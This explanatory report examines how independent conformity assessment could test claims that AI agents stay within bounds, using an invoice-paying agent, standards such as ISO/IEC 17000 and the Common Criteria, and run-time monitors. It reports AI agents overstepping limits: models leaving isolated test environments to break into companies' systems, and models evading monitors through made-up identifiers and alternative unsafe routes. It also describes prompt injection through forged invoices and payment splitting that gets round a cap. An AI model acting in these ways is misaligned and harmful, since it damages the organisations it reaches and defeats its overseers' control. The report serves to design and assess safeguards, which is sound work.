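# Third-party conformity assessment for claims that an AI agent stays within bounds

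## What conformity assessment is, and why it is proposed for AI agents

Conformity assessment means checking whether something meets stated requirements. It includes laboratory testing, factory inspection, auditing and certification. The safety mark on an electric kettle is the result of a conformity assessment, as is the certificate a company shows its customers to prove that it manages their data securely. The field takes its vocabulary from ISO/IEC 17000, a standard that the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission publish together. The current edition (ISO/IEC, 2020) defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled".

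Standards writers want to extend conformity assessment to artificial intelligence. An early working draft, ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024), treats the AI system itself as the object of assessment and is written mainly for certification by an independent body. An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as sending mail, running code or paying bills. Developers increasingly assure buyers that an agent "stays within bounds", where a bound is a stated limit on what the agent may do, reach, spend or disclose. Independent assessment would be useful here because buyers usually have to take the developer's word for it.

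### The parts of an AI agent

An agent is built around a model, a trained neural network that reads text and produces text, including requests for action. The developer adds instructions (the written task and its restrictions), tools (programs that carry out the model's requests), permissions (the accounts, files and sums of money the tools can reach) and an environment (the computers and networks on which everything runs). For example, a small firm might use an agent to pay its invoices, with a limit of 500 euros per payment. The model reads each invoice and decides what to do with it. The bank's payment interface is the tool, and the credential that gives access to the firm's account is the permission.

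The ceiling can be set in more than one of these parts. The developer may have written it into the instructions, where it holds only as long as the model follows them. Or the bank may refuse any larger payment under that credential, whatever the model does. If the firm only watches the agent work, it cannot tell which arrangement it has bought, because in both cases it sees small payments go through and no large ones.

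Inspecting the agent's parts does not help much either. The model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from them what it will do with next month's invoices. The firm may be able to read the instructions, but it still won't know whether the model will follow them. Permissions and environment are settings, often on the provider's own machines. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company runs its models' actions in "sandboxes", virtual computers walled off from other systems, which limit the code a model can execute and keep its actions from affecting anything outside. OpenAI switches off internet access for certain tasks, and in most training and evaluation settings it intends its agents to have no contact with one another. A customer cannot see any of these settings. Trial use is weaker evidence than it seems, because a month of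 honest invoices does not show how the agent would handle a forged one.

### A limit that failed in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several of its models in an isolated environment with no direct internet access. The agents got onto the internet anyway and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July. OpenAI then quarantined the research model that had driven most of the activity, delayed training runs for its most advanced models, and worked with METR and Redwood Research, two outside research organisations, which published their own investigation in August.

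These agents were not a product, and OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards to measure the most they could do, so the episode doesn't show how often a purchased agent oversteps. It is better evidence of how hard it is to notice that a limit has failed. Hugging Face reported the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI made the connection to its agents on 20 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists signals that the company had missed or failed to act on, including an alert from a monitoring tool on 27 June. By OpenAI's own account, an internal team had noticed disallowed internet access as early as late May. OpenAI had set the limit and held the logs, and a customer who has done neither is in a much worse position to notice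 a failure.

Other incidents that summer had different causes. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that a Meta model had broken into another company's systems during a safety test. Irregular, the outside firm involved in the test, attributed the model's internet access to a misconfigured test environment, the same type of mistake Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Everyone assumed that a barrier was in force, but it was not, so the agent had none to break through. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in its own evaluations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off key safety filters, so little except the models'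 own conduct kept them within the test.

An outsider allowed to examine the configuration might well have caught the misconfigured environments in advance. It is harder to say whether anyone could have predicted how the models behaved in the British tests, and Nolan noted that researchers still did not fully understand that behavior.

### Objects, requirements and schemes

Conformity assessment starts with an object, which is whatever the requirements apply to. A specified requirement is a "need or expectation that is stated", and the key word is "stated". It can be detailed or general. *European Standards and conformity assessment*, guidance from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), gives "2 m ± 5 cm" and "at least 300 h watertight" as examples of detailed requirements, and "safe" and "not harmful to health" as examples of general ones. Two competent people with a tape measure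 will agree on whether an object meets the two-metre requirement, but they may disagree about whether it is safe.

For this reason, the draft guidelines on schemes from ISO/IEC (2025), which ISO has since listed as a final draft awaiting approval, recommend stating requirements as results, with limiting values and tolerances where these apply. For example, "The agent makes no payment above 500 euros without a recorded approval" is detailed enough for an assessor to at least begin planning a test, unlike the general requirement "The agent behaves responsibly with money."

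A scheme is the set of rules and procedures that describes the object being assessed, identifies the specified requirements and provides the method of assessment. According to ISO/IEC, every conformity assessment has a scheme, even if nobody has written it down. Whoever writes a scheme has to choose how much to fix in advance. Loose rules fit many products but let two assessors do quite different work under the same name. Tightening the rules makes results consistent, but the scheme then has a narrow scope and adapts slowly, which is a drawback in a field where the products change every few months.

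The definition of a scheme does not require its owner to publish the rules, but a buyer can learn little from a result without them. In August 2026 the US government and the leading AI companies agreed on a voluntary framework for government review of advanced models before release. Nolan reported that the administration did not plan to make the framework public, and a person familiar with the briefing told her that key terms such as "state-of-the-art" had no clear definition. A customer who learned that a model had come through such a review would not know what the review required.

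### From sample to certificate: an electric kettle

Conformity assessment is a sequence of functions: selection, determination, review, decision, attestation and, in many schemes, surveillance. An electric kettle with an earthed metal body is a good example because its requirements are old, numerical and undisputed.

Selection is the planning and preparation. The assessor settles which standard applies and obtains a sample or prototype from the manufacturer.

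Determination is the gathering of evidence. For example, the general safety standard for household appliances, in the edition that IEC (2004) amended, sets deliberately harsh tests to allow for careless owners as well as careful ones. The tester applies a standard probe to every opening, at any angle, and raises the force to 20 newtons where the probe does not enter. The probe must never touch a live part. The tester also runs a heating appliance at 1.15 times its rated power and measures the current that leaks to metal a user could touch, which must not exceed 0.75 milliamperes for a portable earthed appliance. If a vessel could spill in normal use, the tester fills it to the brim with slightly salted water, then pours in at least another quarter of a litre over one minute. The insulation must still withstand a high test voltage afterwards.

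The evidence can also come from the factory. In the United States, where a federal agency, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), requires approval of most electrical equipment in workplaces, the approving laboratory inspects the production line before it certifies anything, as OSHA's *Certification of Workplace Products by Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories* (2010) sets out. (Those laboratories work to American test standards, so the IEC figures above illustrate the kind of limit and not the exact American one.)

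The next step is review, in which someone considers whether the sample, methods and results were suitable and sufficient. The decision follows, and ISO/IEC treats it as the defining activity of the process. It is a conclusion about whether the evidence has shown that the requirements are met. A test report is not such a decision, because its results apply only to the items tested.

Attestation means issuing a statement, based on that decision, that the object meets the requirements. For the kettle, this is a certificate and the right to put the laboratory's mark on every unit. Attestation by an independent third party is called certification, and other bodies may vouch for that party's competence through accreditation. The statement is meant to give assurance but carries no legal guarantee by itself.

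The laboratory examined one kettle, or a few, but the mark goes on a hundred thousand. The mark is justified on the untested kettles because they are the same as the tested ones. Surveillance, the systematic repetition of assessment activities to keep the statement valid, checks that this remains true. Under the OSHA programme, the laboratory returns to each factory periodically to confirm that the kettles now being made are identical to the one it tested. If somebody later repairs or modifies a kettle in a way that changes its design or features, even inadvertently, the approval lapses for that kettle.

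Software is easier to assess than kettles in one respect, because copies of a model can be exactly alike. But each customer connects the agent to different tools and accounts and feeds it different text, and the provider can replace the model overnight without changing the product's name. A rule that any design change voids the approval is workable for kettles, but under that rule an agent's certificate might last only a few weeks.

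### Claims as objects, and negative results

ISO/IEC 17000 includes claims among its examples of what can be assessed for conformity, alongside products, processes, services, data, designs, persons and organisations. An assessor can therefore assess a single claim about an AI agent. A buyer wants to know whether a particular claim is true, and rarely needs certification that the agent is good in every respect, which nobody knows how to provide.

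The standard distinguishes verification, which confirms that a claim about past events is true, from validation, which confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. "The agent made no payment above 500 euros during the trial" calls for verification, and good records may be enough. Validation, which is needed for "The agent will make no payment above 500 euros", gives weaker assurance because it confirms only that the claim is plausible. "Stays within bounds" can refer to the past or the future, and sellers and buyers will both be tempted to treat a claim about the past as a claim about the future.

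An assessment can also have a negative outcome, according to a note to the ISO definition. An assessor might show that the ceiling fails by getting the agent to pay out 600 euros, or might finish with too little evidence to show that the ceiling holds. The second outcome is perhaps more likely for agents. Neither leads to an attestation, because an attestation is by definition a statement that the requirements have been fulfilled. The public therefore cannot tell an agent that failed from one whose developer never applied, unless the scheme publishes refusals.

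The 2024 draft for AI systems lists 25 candidate properties for conformity assessment, from accuracy to verifiability. Keeping to permitted limits is not among them, though controllability comes close. In a note beside the list, the ISO/IEC drafters warned that a property cannot be assessed if nobody can express it as specified requirements. That may rule out much of what people hope for from an agent, such as good judgement about an unusual request, but probably not a spending ceiling. A claim that an agent keeps to a bound is therefore suitable for third-party assessment only if someone other than the developer can test it well enough to vouch for the result. Certified products have failed before, so a certificate alone does not prove that an agent stays within bounds.

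A further question is whether valid certificates for every part of an AI agent would entitle anyone to certify the whole agent. One firm may supply the model, another the tools and a third the cloud environment, while the buyer sets the permissions, and any of them can change its part without consulting the others. Reassessing the assembled agent after every change would be slow and expensive. One alternative is to certify the parts separately and rely on those certificates for the whole. For electrical equipment in the United States, however, OSHA requires approval of the finished product, not of the fuses and capacitors that the factory installs in it.

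## Turning "stays within bounds" into a claim that can be tested

Suppose the invoice-paying agent now works for a larger firm, where it takes invoices from a mailbox, matches each one to an order in the accounting system and instructs the bank to pay. The developer promises that the agent stays within bounds. When pressed for specifics, the developer says the agent never pays more than €5,000 on one invoice without a person's approval and never sends invoice data outside the firm.

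The promise about data is false as worded, because the agent cannot pay an invoice without telling the bank whom to pay and how much. If the model runs on its developer's servers, every invoice the agent reads also leaves the firm in full. The developer presumably meant something narrower, but an assessor cannot test that narrower claim until somebody writes it down.

### The forbidden event

The first bound is the ceiling of €5,000 on payments without approval. If the agent receives an invoice for €6,000 and pays it in two instalments of €3,000, each payment is below the ceiling, so the developer could argue that nothing went wrong. The forbidden event therefore has to be defined by the total paid on an invoice. It occurs when the agent, without approval, sends the bank an order that takes that total above €5,000.

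"Approval" needs an equally careful definition, because under a loose one the agent could meet the requirement by pressing the approval button itself. A named employee should approve the specific invoice, payee and amount before the order goes out, using a screen that the agent cannot operate.

Even this version allows more than a buyer might expect. A fraudster who sends ten forged invoices for €4,900 each could collect €49,000 without making the claim false. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a theoretical study of run-time checks on agents, uses the example of an email and payments assistant that instead caps total daily transfers to any one recipient. That cap would catch the ten invoices if they all named the same account. The firm is responsible for choosing the limit, and no assessment can make up for a badly chosen one.

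The bound on data can be tested if it is written as a list of destinations and what each may receive. The bank may receive the payee, account number, amount and a payment reference. The company that hosts the model may receive the invoice text. Nobody else may receive anything, and any other transmission of invoice content is a forbidden event. The payment reference is a weak spot because it is free text that the payee can read, so a misled agent could leak another supplier's prices by copying them into it. The developer can prevent this by generating the reference from the invoice number instead of letting the model write it.

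### Enforced and behavioural bounds

A ceiling that exists only in the agent's instructions is a behavioural bound, which holds only if the model follows it. The developer can instead put a small program, here called a gate, between the model and the bank. The gate holds the bank credential, keeps a running total for each invoice, and rejects any order that breaks the rule. The ceiling is then an enforced bound, meaning that a mechanism outside the model blocks the forbidden action whatever the model outputs.

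A bound enforced by a payment gate needs different evidence from a behavioural bound. An assessor can read the gate's code, check that no other route leads to the bank, and try to get a payment past the gate. A behavioural bound has no such code to read, so the assessor has to watch the model handle many invoices, including hostile ones, and generalise from what it did.

An enforced bound can also depend on a behavioural one. The gate requires a manager's approval, but a manager who reads the model's summary ("urgent, already agreed with the director") may approve a payment that would have looked suspicious from the invoice. The value of the approval then depends on the model's honesty, which is behavioural. Showing the manager the original invoice removes much of that dependence.

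### The rest of the claim

The claim has to specify which versions of the model, the instructions and the gate make up "the agent". The configuration and tools matter just as much. One extra zero in a rule file turns €5,000 into €50,000, and a web browser added later would give the agent a new way to send data out and perhaps a way to log in to the bank's website. The claim also has to specify the environment, which includes the network the agent runs on and the people who approve its payments.

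The claim also needs to specify an attacker. An outsider who can email forged invoices is a much weaker attacker than a bookkeeper with a password, so a claim that holds against the outsider may fail against the bookkeeper.

No number of tests can show that an agent never fails, so the claim should state a failure rate. That rate has to be low enough for the volume of work. At 2,000 invoices a month, one failure in 10,000 means two or three forbidden payments a year. The rate also depends on the mix of invoices. The rate on honest invoices is a poor guide to the rate on forged ones, and an attacker who finds one document that works will send it again, so the claim should name the test set. It should also give a confidence level, which describes the test procedure. At 95 per cent, an agent that fails more often than claimed would pass at most one time in twenty. Showing a lower failure rate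 takes more test invoices. Finally, the claim should state how long it remains valid.

With invented version numbers, the claim about the ceiling now reads:

> Agent 3.2 consists of model build 0914, instruction file 12 and payment gate 2.1 under rule file R-7. Its only tools are the firm's invoice mailbox, accounting system and bank interface. The gate runs on the firm's network as drawn in plan N-3, and the model runs on the developer's servers. An outsider can send the agent any email or invoice but cannot log in to the firm's systems. The agent commits a violation if it sends an order that takes the total paid on an invoice above €5,000 before a named employee has approved that invoice, payee and amount. Under these conditions, it does so on fewer than one in 10,000 invoices of the mix in test plan P-4, with 95 per cent confidence. The claim runs for six months from 1 January 2027, or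 until any named part changes, if sooner.

No marketing department would print this. But a stranger could set out to prove it wrong, which nobody could do with the original promise.

### What a record of events can refute

Computer scientists have a precise name for a requirement that a log can refute. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat an execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences, namely the acceptable ones. A safety property rules out some "bad thing". If an execution σ violates a safety property P, there is a point i by which the bad thing has happened, and no continuation β can repair it:

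σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ∀β: σᵢβ ∉ P

Here σᵢ is the record of the first i states. In the example, the bad thing happens when the agent sends an unapproved order that takes an invoice to €6,000. A refund the next day does not undo the violation. Neither does a late approval, because the claim requires an earlier one. Without the word "earlier", the developer could answer every violation by saying the approval would come later.

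A liveness property requires that some "good thing" eventually happens, such as "the agent eventually pays every approved invoice." An invoice that has gone unpaid for three years does not refute this claim, because the agent might still pay it. Adding a 30-day deadline turns the claim into a safety property, which an assessor can refute using a log.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The distinction matters to a buyer because an agent that pays nothing keeps both of the developer's bounds. The firm also wants its suppliers paid, so the assessor should test the bounds on an agent that is doing its job. Ray notes that statistical guarantees for agents have a similar loophole, since a rule that blocks every action can satisfy them.

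A finite log can refute a safety property, for example by recording a single unapproved €6,000 payment, but it can never prove that the property holds, because the next entry may be a violation. A log with no violations leaves some doubt however long it is, and the failure rate and confidence level in the claim quantify that doubt.

### What a monitor can enforce

An enforced bound needs a mechanism that stops a violation before it happens. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) examines mechanisms that only watch a program's steps and halt the program when the next step would break a rule. Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, because it has no access to the program's future steps or to the other things the program might have done. Schneider modelled the monitor as a simple machine that changes state as it reads each step. To forbid sending messages after reading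 a file, the machine needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and it allows no sends in the second.

For the invoice agent, the gate's state is the total T already paid on each invoice. The gate allows an order for amount a if T + a ≤ 5,000 or if a recorded approval covers the new total. When it allows an order, it adds a to T. If the agent tries to pay €6,000 in two halves without approval, the gate allows the first €3,000 and refuses the second. A rule that checked each order separately would allow both. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes most defences shipped with agents as checking calls one at a time, although an instruction planted in an email can steer an agent into a harmful sequence of individually ordinary calls.

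Somebody must also translate the written limit into a rule that a machine can check. *VIGIL* (2026) presents a monitor that does this for agent "skills", add-on packages whose usage limits are typically written in ordinary prose. Faithful translation is hard because, as Schneider points out, a ban on sending is only as good as its definition of "send", and a system may contain many ways to send a message, some of them deeply buried. The monitor must detect all of them, and the program it monitors must not be able to tamper with it. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports measurements in which models got past authentication checks with user identifiers they had made up, and found other unsafe paths after a monitor had blocked the direct one. The invoice agent should therefore have no way to write to the list of approvals.

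The bound on data is harder to enforce than the ceiling. Schneider's two-state rule would stop the agent from paying anything, because the agent has to read an invoice before it pays. A monitor also can't enforce the exact absence of information flow, because that depends on what would have happened in other executions, so in practice it enforces something stricter. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) built a monitor of this type, called Tether, for agents that run commands on a computer. It runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, watches the command's requests to the operating system and holds back network traffic until it has checked the rules. It also labels files as sensitive and passes the label on when data moves. If an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it and repeats the upload command, Tether allows the first upload and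 blocks the second. When a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data moved between them, even if none did.

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on two sets of recorded coding tasks, with a total of 344 attacking runs and 1,590 harmless ones. Among the runs within its scope, Tether blocked every attack and wrongly stopped 2.3 per cent of the harmless runs in one set and 5.0 per cent in the other. That is a strong result, but the scope excludes interactions that Tether cannot trace in detail and can only block altogether, such as database queries. It also excludes attacks that break no rule about the flow of data, such as a payment of €4,900 to a plausible but fake supplier.

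The guarantee also depends on components that the researchers assumed were sound, including the operating system's kernel and the network proxy, and they excluded escapes from the sandbox. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got onto the internet from an isolated test environment, so an assessor could hardly accept that exclusion without investigating it.

### Interests, deception and stopping

Some of the broader promises sellers make, such as "acts in the user's interest", are hard to test. Suppose the agent pays an invoice on the day it arrives. Whether that served the firm depends on what discount was available, whether the firm needed the cash a week later and what would have happened if the agent had waited. The log records only what did happen, and two competent finance managers could read it and disagree. A developer can turn parts of the promise into testable rules, such as "pays only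 suppliers on the approved list" or "takes every early-payment discount above 2 per cent". But together these are still a list of specific rules, and selling them as loyalty to the user would be misleading.

"Does not deceive" looks easier to test where false statements are concerned, because a false statement is an event. If the agent reports an invoice as paid, an assessor can look for the payment on the bank statement, and a gate could hold back any report that does not match. But deception also includes true statements chosen to mislead, and it depends on what the agent took to be true. Someone has to interpret text to decide such cases.

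Ray makes the same distinction. A program can add up transfers exactly, but only a fallible judge can decide whether an email "contains PII" (personally identifiable information), and that judge will miss some cases and raise false alarms on others. A gate that relies on the judge will enforce its mistakes too. For rules like these, Ray uses "certified" only for a limit on risk under explicit statistical assumptions. I expect most claims about honesty can be certified only in this sense, if at all.

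"Stops when told" is easier to test if it specifies when the agent must stop. "Eventually stops" is a liveness property, so no log can refute it, because the agent could still stop later. A testable version is "sends no order after the stop command reaches the gate". This is a safety property, and the gate can enforce it by refusing everything from then on.

"Confirms within ten seconds that it has stopped" is also a safety property, because eleven seconds of silence refute it. But a monitor that can only block actions cannot enforce it, because blocking actions does not produce a missing confirmation. Schneider made this point about guaranteeing access to a resource within a fixed waiting time. A monitor can enforce a limit measured in execution steps by stopping the program from taking more of them, but it cannot enforce a limit measured in seconds because it cannot stop the clock. An assessor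 can still measure how quickly the agent confirms, but should not call the time limit enforced.

Payments complicate this further because they may be irreversible. A stop command does not recall an order sent one second earlier, so the claim has to cover what happens to orders already in transit.

### Past runs and future invoices

The claim "the agent stayed within bounds in these runs" needs verification, while "the agent will stay within bounds" needs validation, which ISO/IEC tie to "a specific intended use or application". Both require objective evidence, but they involve very different work.

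Suppose the agent handled 4,000 invoices in a trial. To verify that it kept to the ceiling, the assessor gets the statement from the bank rather than the agent, matches every payment to an invoice, adds up the payments on each invoice and checks that every total above €5,000 has an earlier approval. A careful accountant could do this without knowing about neural networks. The bound on data is harder to verify because the evidence comes from network equipment, whose records don't show data sent through a channel it wasn't recording.

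Validation follows that work. The assessor has to establish that the version on sale is the one used in the trial, that the buyer's settings match and that future invoices will resemble the tested ones. For the gate, most of the support comes from its design. The assessor can show why an order above the ceiling cannot reach the bank, then try to prove that reasoning wrong. For a ceiling in the instructions, the support is statistical and weakens as the invoices change. Because validation applies to a "specific intended use", a validation for this firm does not extend to a hospital that connects the same agent to its billing system.

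### How the Common Criteria give a claim its form

Security evaluators have had a standard form for such claims for decades. The Common Criteria, also published as ISO/IEC 15408, are the international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. Part 1 (2022) calls the exact thing under evaluation the target of evaluation. It may be a product, part of a product or several products together, in a configuration that the accompanying guidance specifies. Everything outside the target's boundary is the operational environment.

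The developer states the claim in a document called the Security Target. It begins with the security problem: the threats (who might do what to which asset), the organisation's own policies and the assumptions about the environment. Next come the objectives, divided between the target and its environment. The Security Target then translates the target's objectives into functional requirements, written in a standard language so that buyers can compare products. Every threat must have an objective that addresses it, and every objective must serve some threat, policy or assumption, so gaps and padding both show up. Before the evaluation, the document is an agreement between developer and evaluator on what to examine. Afterwards it tells the buyer what they examined. (The lowest assurance level is an exception: Part 5 of the Common Criteria (2022) accepts a limited Security Target there, which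 lists the functional requirements without deriving them from threats.)

A Protection Profile is a reusable set of requirements for a type of product. An association of accountants could write one for invoice-paying agents, and each developer could then write a Security Target that conforms to it. The buyer would no longer have to work out whether two developers meant the same thing by "approval".

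A short Security Target for the example might look like the table below. Its labels follow the style of the US National Security Agency's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999) for operating systems.

| Part | Draft entry |
|---|---|
| Target of evaluation | Payment gate 2.1, with its approval screen and outbound network proxy, under rule file R-7. The model, its instructions, the mailbox and the accounting system are outside. |
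| Assets | The money in the firm's account; the content of its invoices. |
| Threats | T.FORGED: an outsider sends documents that lead the model to request a forbidden payment or transmission. T.SPLIT: the model divides a large payment into small ones. T.SELF: the model tries to record an approval itself. |
| Policy | P.APPROVAL: a named employee approves any order that takes an invoice's total above €5,000. |
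| Assumptions | A.ROUTE: the firm gives the bank credential only to the gate and sends all of the agent's outbound traffic through the proxy. A.APPROVER: approvers read the original invoice and keep their passwords to themselves. A.HOST: the model's host does not pass invoice text on. |
| Objectives for the target | O.CEILING: stop orders that break P.APPROVAL. O.DATA: stop invoice content from going to unlisted destinations. O.RECORD: keep a record that the model cannot alter. |
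| Objectives for the environment | OE.ROUTE, OE.APPROVER and OE.HOST: the firm and the host make the three assumptions true. |
| Functional requirements | Access control: the gate adds each order to the invoice's total before deciding, and accepts approvals only from its own screen. Information flow control: the proxy passes only listed data to listed destinations. Audit: the gate logs every order, refusal and approval with a reliable time. |

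The draft leaves the model outside the target and treats it as a possible source of attacks. The evaluators therefore do not have to predict what the model will do, and the developer can replace the model without changing what they evaluated. That would ease the problem of certificates that last only a few weeks. However, excluding the model also narrows the claim. The Common Criteria forbid presenting the evaluation of part of a product as the evaluation of the whole, so the developer could advertise a certified payment gate but not a certified agent.

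If the ceiling were only an instruction to the model, the target would have to include the model. The evaluators would then need a functional requirement about the model's conduct and a way to test it, but the standard language was not written for that.

The fifth edition of ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026) appeared in May, with changes mainly to terminology and detail. Its introduction warns that an evaluation is meaningful only in the context of the properties evaluated and the methods used, and it advises buyers to check whether that context fits their own situation.

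### Assumptions that empty the claim

Evaluators take the assumptions in a Security Target as true. The Common Criteria states that "they are not tested in any way". This is usually reasonable, because nobody can evaluate a payment gate's entire environment along with the gate. But it also means a developer can get a certificate more easily by listing as an assumption something it would otherwise have to demonstrate.

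Suppose the developer enforces both bounds only through instructions to the model and adds the assumption "all incoming documents are trustworthy" to the Security Target. Forged invoices then no longer count as a threat, so the evaluators have no reason to try a PDF with hidden text instructing the model to pay €20,000 at once. The agent may pass even if it would obey such text every time. Every statement in the certificate could be true, yet it would give the firm no assurance about documents from strangers, which it receives every day. The same assumption would do less harm in the draft above, because the gate blocks an unapproved €20,000 order whether or not anyone expected a forgery.

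The standard contains some protection against this. Developers may make assumptions about the environment but not about the target itself, so they cannot assume that "the model follows its instructions" once the model is inside the boundary. The evaluation of the Security Target is also supposed to help expose unrealistic assumptions. The Common Criteria's examples of misleading product descriptions include a firewall that works securely only if everyone who can connect through it is benign.

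Real evaluations have nevertheless relied on generous assumptions. The NSA profile was meant for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and was explicitly unsuitable against determined, well-funded attackers. It also assumed that any other system the product communicated with was under the same management and followed the same security policy. Microsoft's Windows 2000 passed an evaluation against this profile in October 2002. NIAP, the US body that oversees such evaluations, stated the conditions openly in its *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002). The report named the exact editions, service pack and hotfix, and described the expected setting as "a relatively benign environment". It allowed that users might try to get around the controls, but it assumed trustworthy administrators and a single management domain for the whole network. An office that connected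 its computers to the open internet was outside those conditions, and someone who heard only that Windows 2000 was certified would not have known that.

One way to catch an empty claim is to check whether the attacker named in the threats could make any of its assumptions false. A.ROUTE is acceptable because a dishonest supplier cannot give the agent a second bank credential, and the firm can confirm the assumption by checking its own settings. "All incoming documents are trustworthy" is not acceptable, because the supplier can make it false by sending one forged invoice.

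## What a certificate covers: an organisation, a process, a product or a claim

A buyer who asks about the €5,000 ceiling may get a certificate in reply. Certificates for very different things look much alike, with a logo, the number of a standard and an expiry date. The table gives invented wording for four documents that the developer of the invoice-paying agent might hold.

| Object | What the document might attest |
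|---|---|
| A management system (ISO/IEC 42001) | The developer runs a management system for AI that meets the standard. Scope: development and support of accounting agents. |
| An organisation's controls (SOC 2 report) | In the auditor's opinion, the controls that the developer describes worked effectively from January to June. |
| A product | Payment gate 2.1, under rule file R-7, meets the requirements in its Security Target. |
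| A single claim (ISO/IEC 17029) | During the March trial, agent 3.2 sent no order that took an invoice above €5,000 without earlier approval. |

All four could be genuine while the agent overpays in July.

### Management systems and controls

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for how an organisation manages its work on AI. The organisation has to set a policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, choose controls, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) points out that the standard is not a technical specification for individual AI systems. The certificate gives the buyer some reason to think that somebody at the developer considered the risk of wrong payments and recorded what to do about it, but the buyer can't learn from it what they decided.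 The developer could conform with a payment ceiling of €50,000, or with one that the model sometimes ignores, if it had assessed that risk and accepted it. For the same reason, the rules for certifiers forbid putting a management-system mark on a product.

A SOC 2 report covers an organisation's controls over its information systems. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) owns the criteria that licensed independent accountants use to assess these controls (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). The developer describes its system and controls, and the accountant gives an opinion. A "type 1" report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a "type 2" report also covers how they worked over a period of months.

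One such control might require two people to approve every change to the gate's rule file. The accountant would check a sample of changes for two approvals each. If none are missing, the buyer has decent evidence that nobody raised the ceiling without a second person's approval, though two people can still approve a wrong number.

If the developer lists the ceiling as a control, the accountant can test that too. Auditors often test an automated control on a single case, because a program that blocks a €6,000 order today will block the same order tomorrow if nobody changes it. That reasoning works for the gate but not for a ceiling in the model's instructions, because the model may refuse one forged invoice and pay the next.

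The report may also list controls that customers have to operate themselves, and it may leave out suppliers such as the company that hosts the model. A buyer should read these passages first, because they work like the assumptions in a Security Target. The AICPA has proposed changes to the criteria, and comments close on 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). It has separately proposed revising the rules for describing the system (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*).

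### Products and claims

A product certificate is the most useful of the four for an enforced ceiling, because the evaluators examined the mechanism that blocks payments above it. But the certificate covers only the stated version, and it can't establish that the buyer installed the mechanism on the only route to the bank.

ISO/IEC 17029 (2019) sets out requirements for bodies that validate or verify claims. In greenhouse-gas reporting, for example, a company declares its emissions for a year and an independent body checks the figure. The same arrangement would suit the claim about the March trial, or a claim that the agent will keep to the ceiling in future.

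The buyer would then have a document that addresses the right question. However, the introduction to ISO/IEC 17029 distinguishes validation and verification from certification, which attests conformity for a defined period. A validation or verification statement issued in January therefore doesn't assure the buyer that anyone will check again in June. The standard also leaves the detailed rules for each type of claim to a "programme", its term for a scheme. A programme for spending ceilings would have to specify how many invoices to test, how adversarial to make them and how many failures to allow.

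Some assessments cover more than one object. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a rubric that rates both the development process and the quality of its outcomes. Rating both gives a reader more evidence, provided the ratings stay separate, because a good process does not make up for an agent that overpays.

### The text of AIUC-1

AIUC-1 also combines a review of the organisation with tests of the agent. It is a private standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a US startup that also sells insurance for them. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, reproduces the requirements and controls in full. The 51 current requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society.

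Many of the requirements concern documentation. The developer needs a policy on customer data, a plan for responding to harmful outputs, a record of where it processes data and a named person who approves each type of change. Others call for technical safeguards, such as limits on the services an agent can reach. Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits against the standard, says the work includes reviewing production code, configuration and logs.

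Six requirements call for outside testing at least every three months, covering resistance to attack, harmful outputs, out-of-scope outputs, customer-defined risks, hallucinations (invented statements) and tool calls. For misuse in cyberattacks or weapons development, the core evidence is test results from the developer of the underlying model.

Two requirements bear on the payment ceiling. D003 covers safeguards against unauthorised tool calls and lists measures a developer "should" take, including approved lists of functions, checks on parameters, transaction caps and logging. It lists human approval for sensitive operations only as a measure a developer "may" take. D004 requires outside experts to test whether the agent's tool calls can carry out unauthorised actions, reach restricted information or exceed the agent's intended scope. A copy of D004 in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing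 of tool calls* labels it mandatory and specifies a report with the risks tested, the methods, the findings and a timetable for fixes.

AIUC gives the example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund or picks the wrong payment tool. The developer supplies its authorisation settings, transaction limits and records of tool calls, and a tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. This addresses the buyer's question of whether the agent stays within bounds much more directly than an audit of the developer's management does.

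AIUC-1 lets the developer choose the size of the payment cap, and its published requirements set no maximum failure rate or confidence level. Having a named employee approve large payments corresponds to an optional control (a "may"), as does keeping a log that nobody can alter afterwards. An agent that needs approval above €5,000 and one that pays €50,000 on its own could therefore both qualify. A €5,000 cap on each transaction would also allow an agent to pay a €6,000 invoice in two halves without approval.

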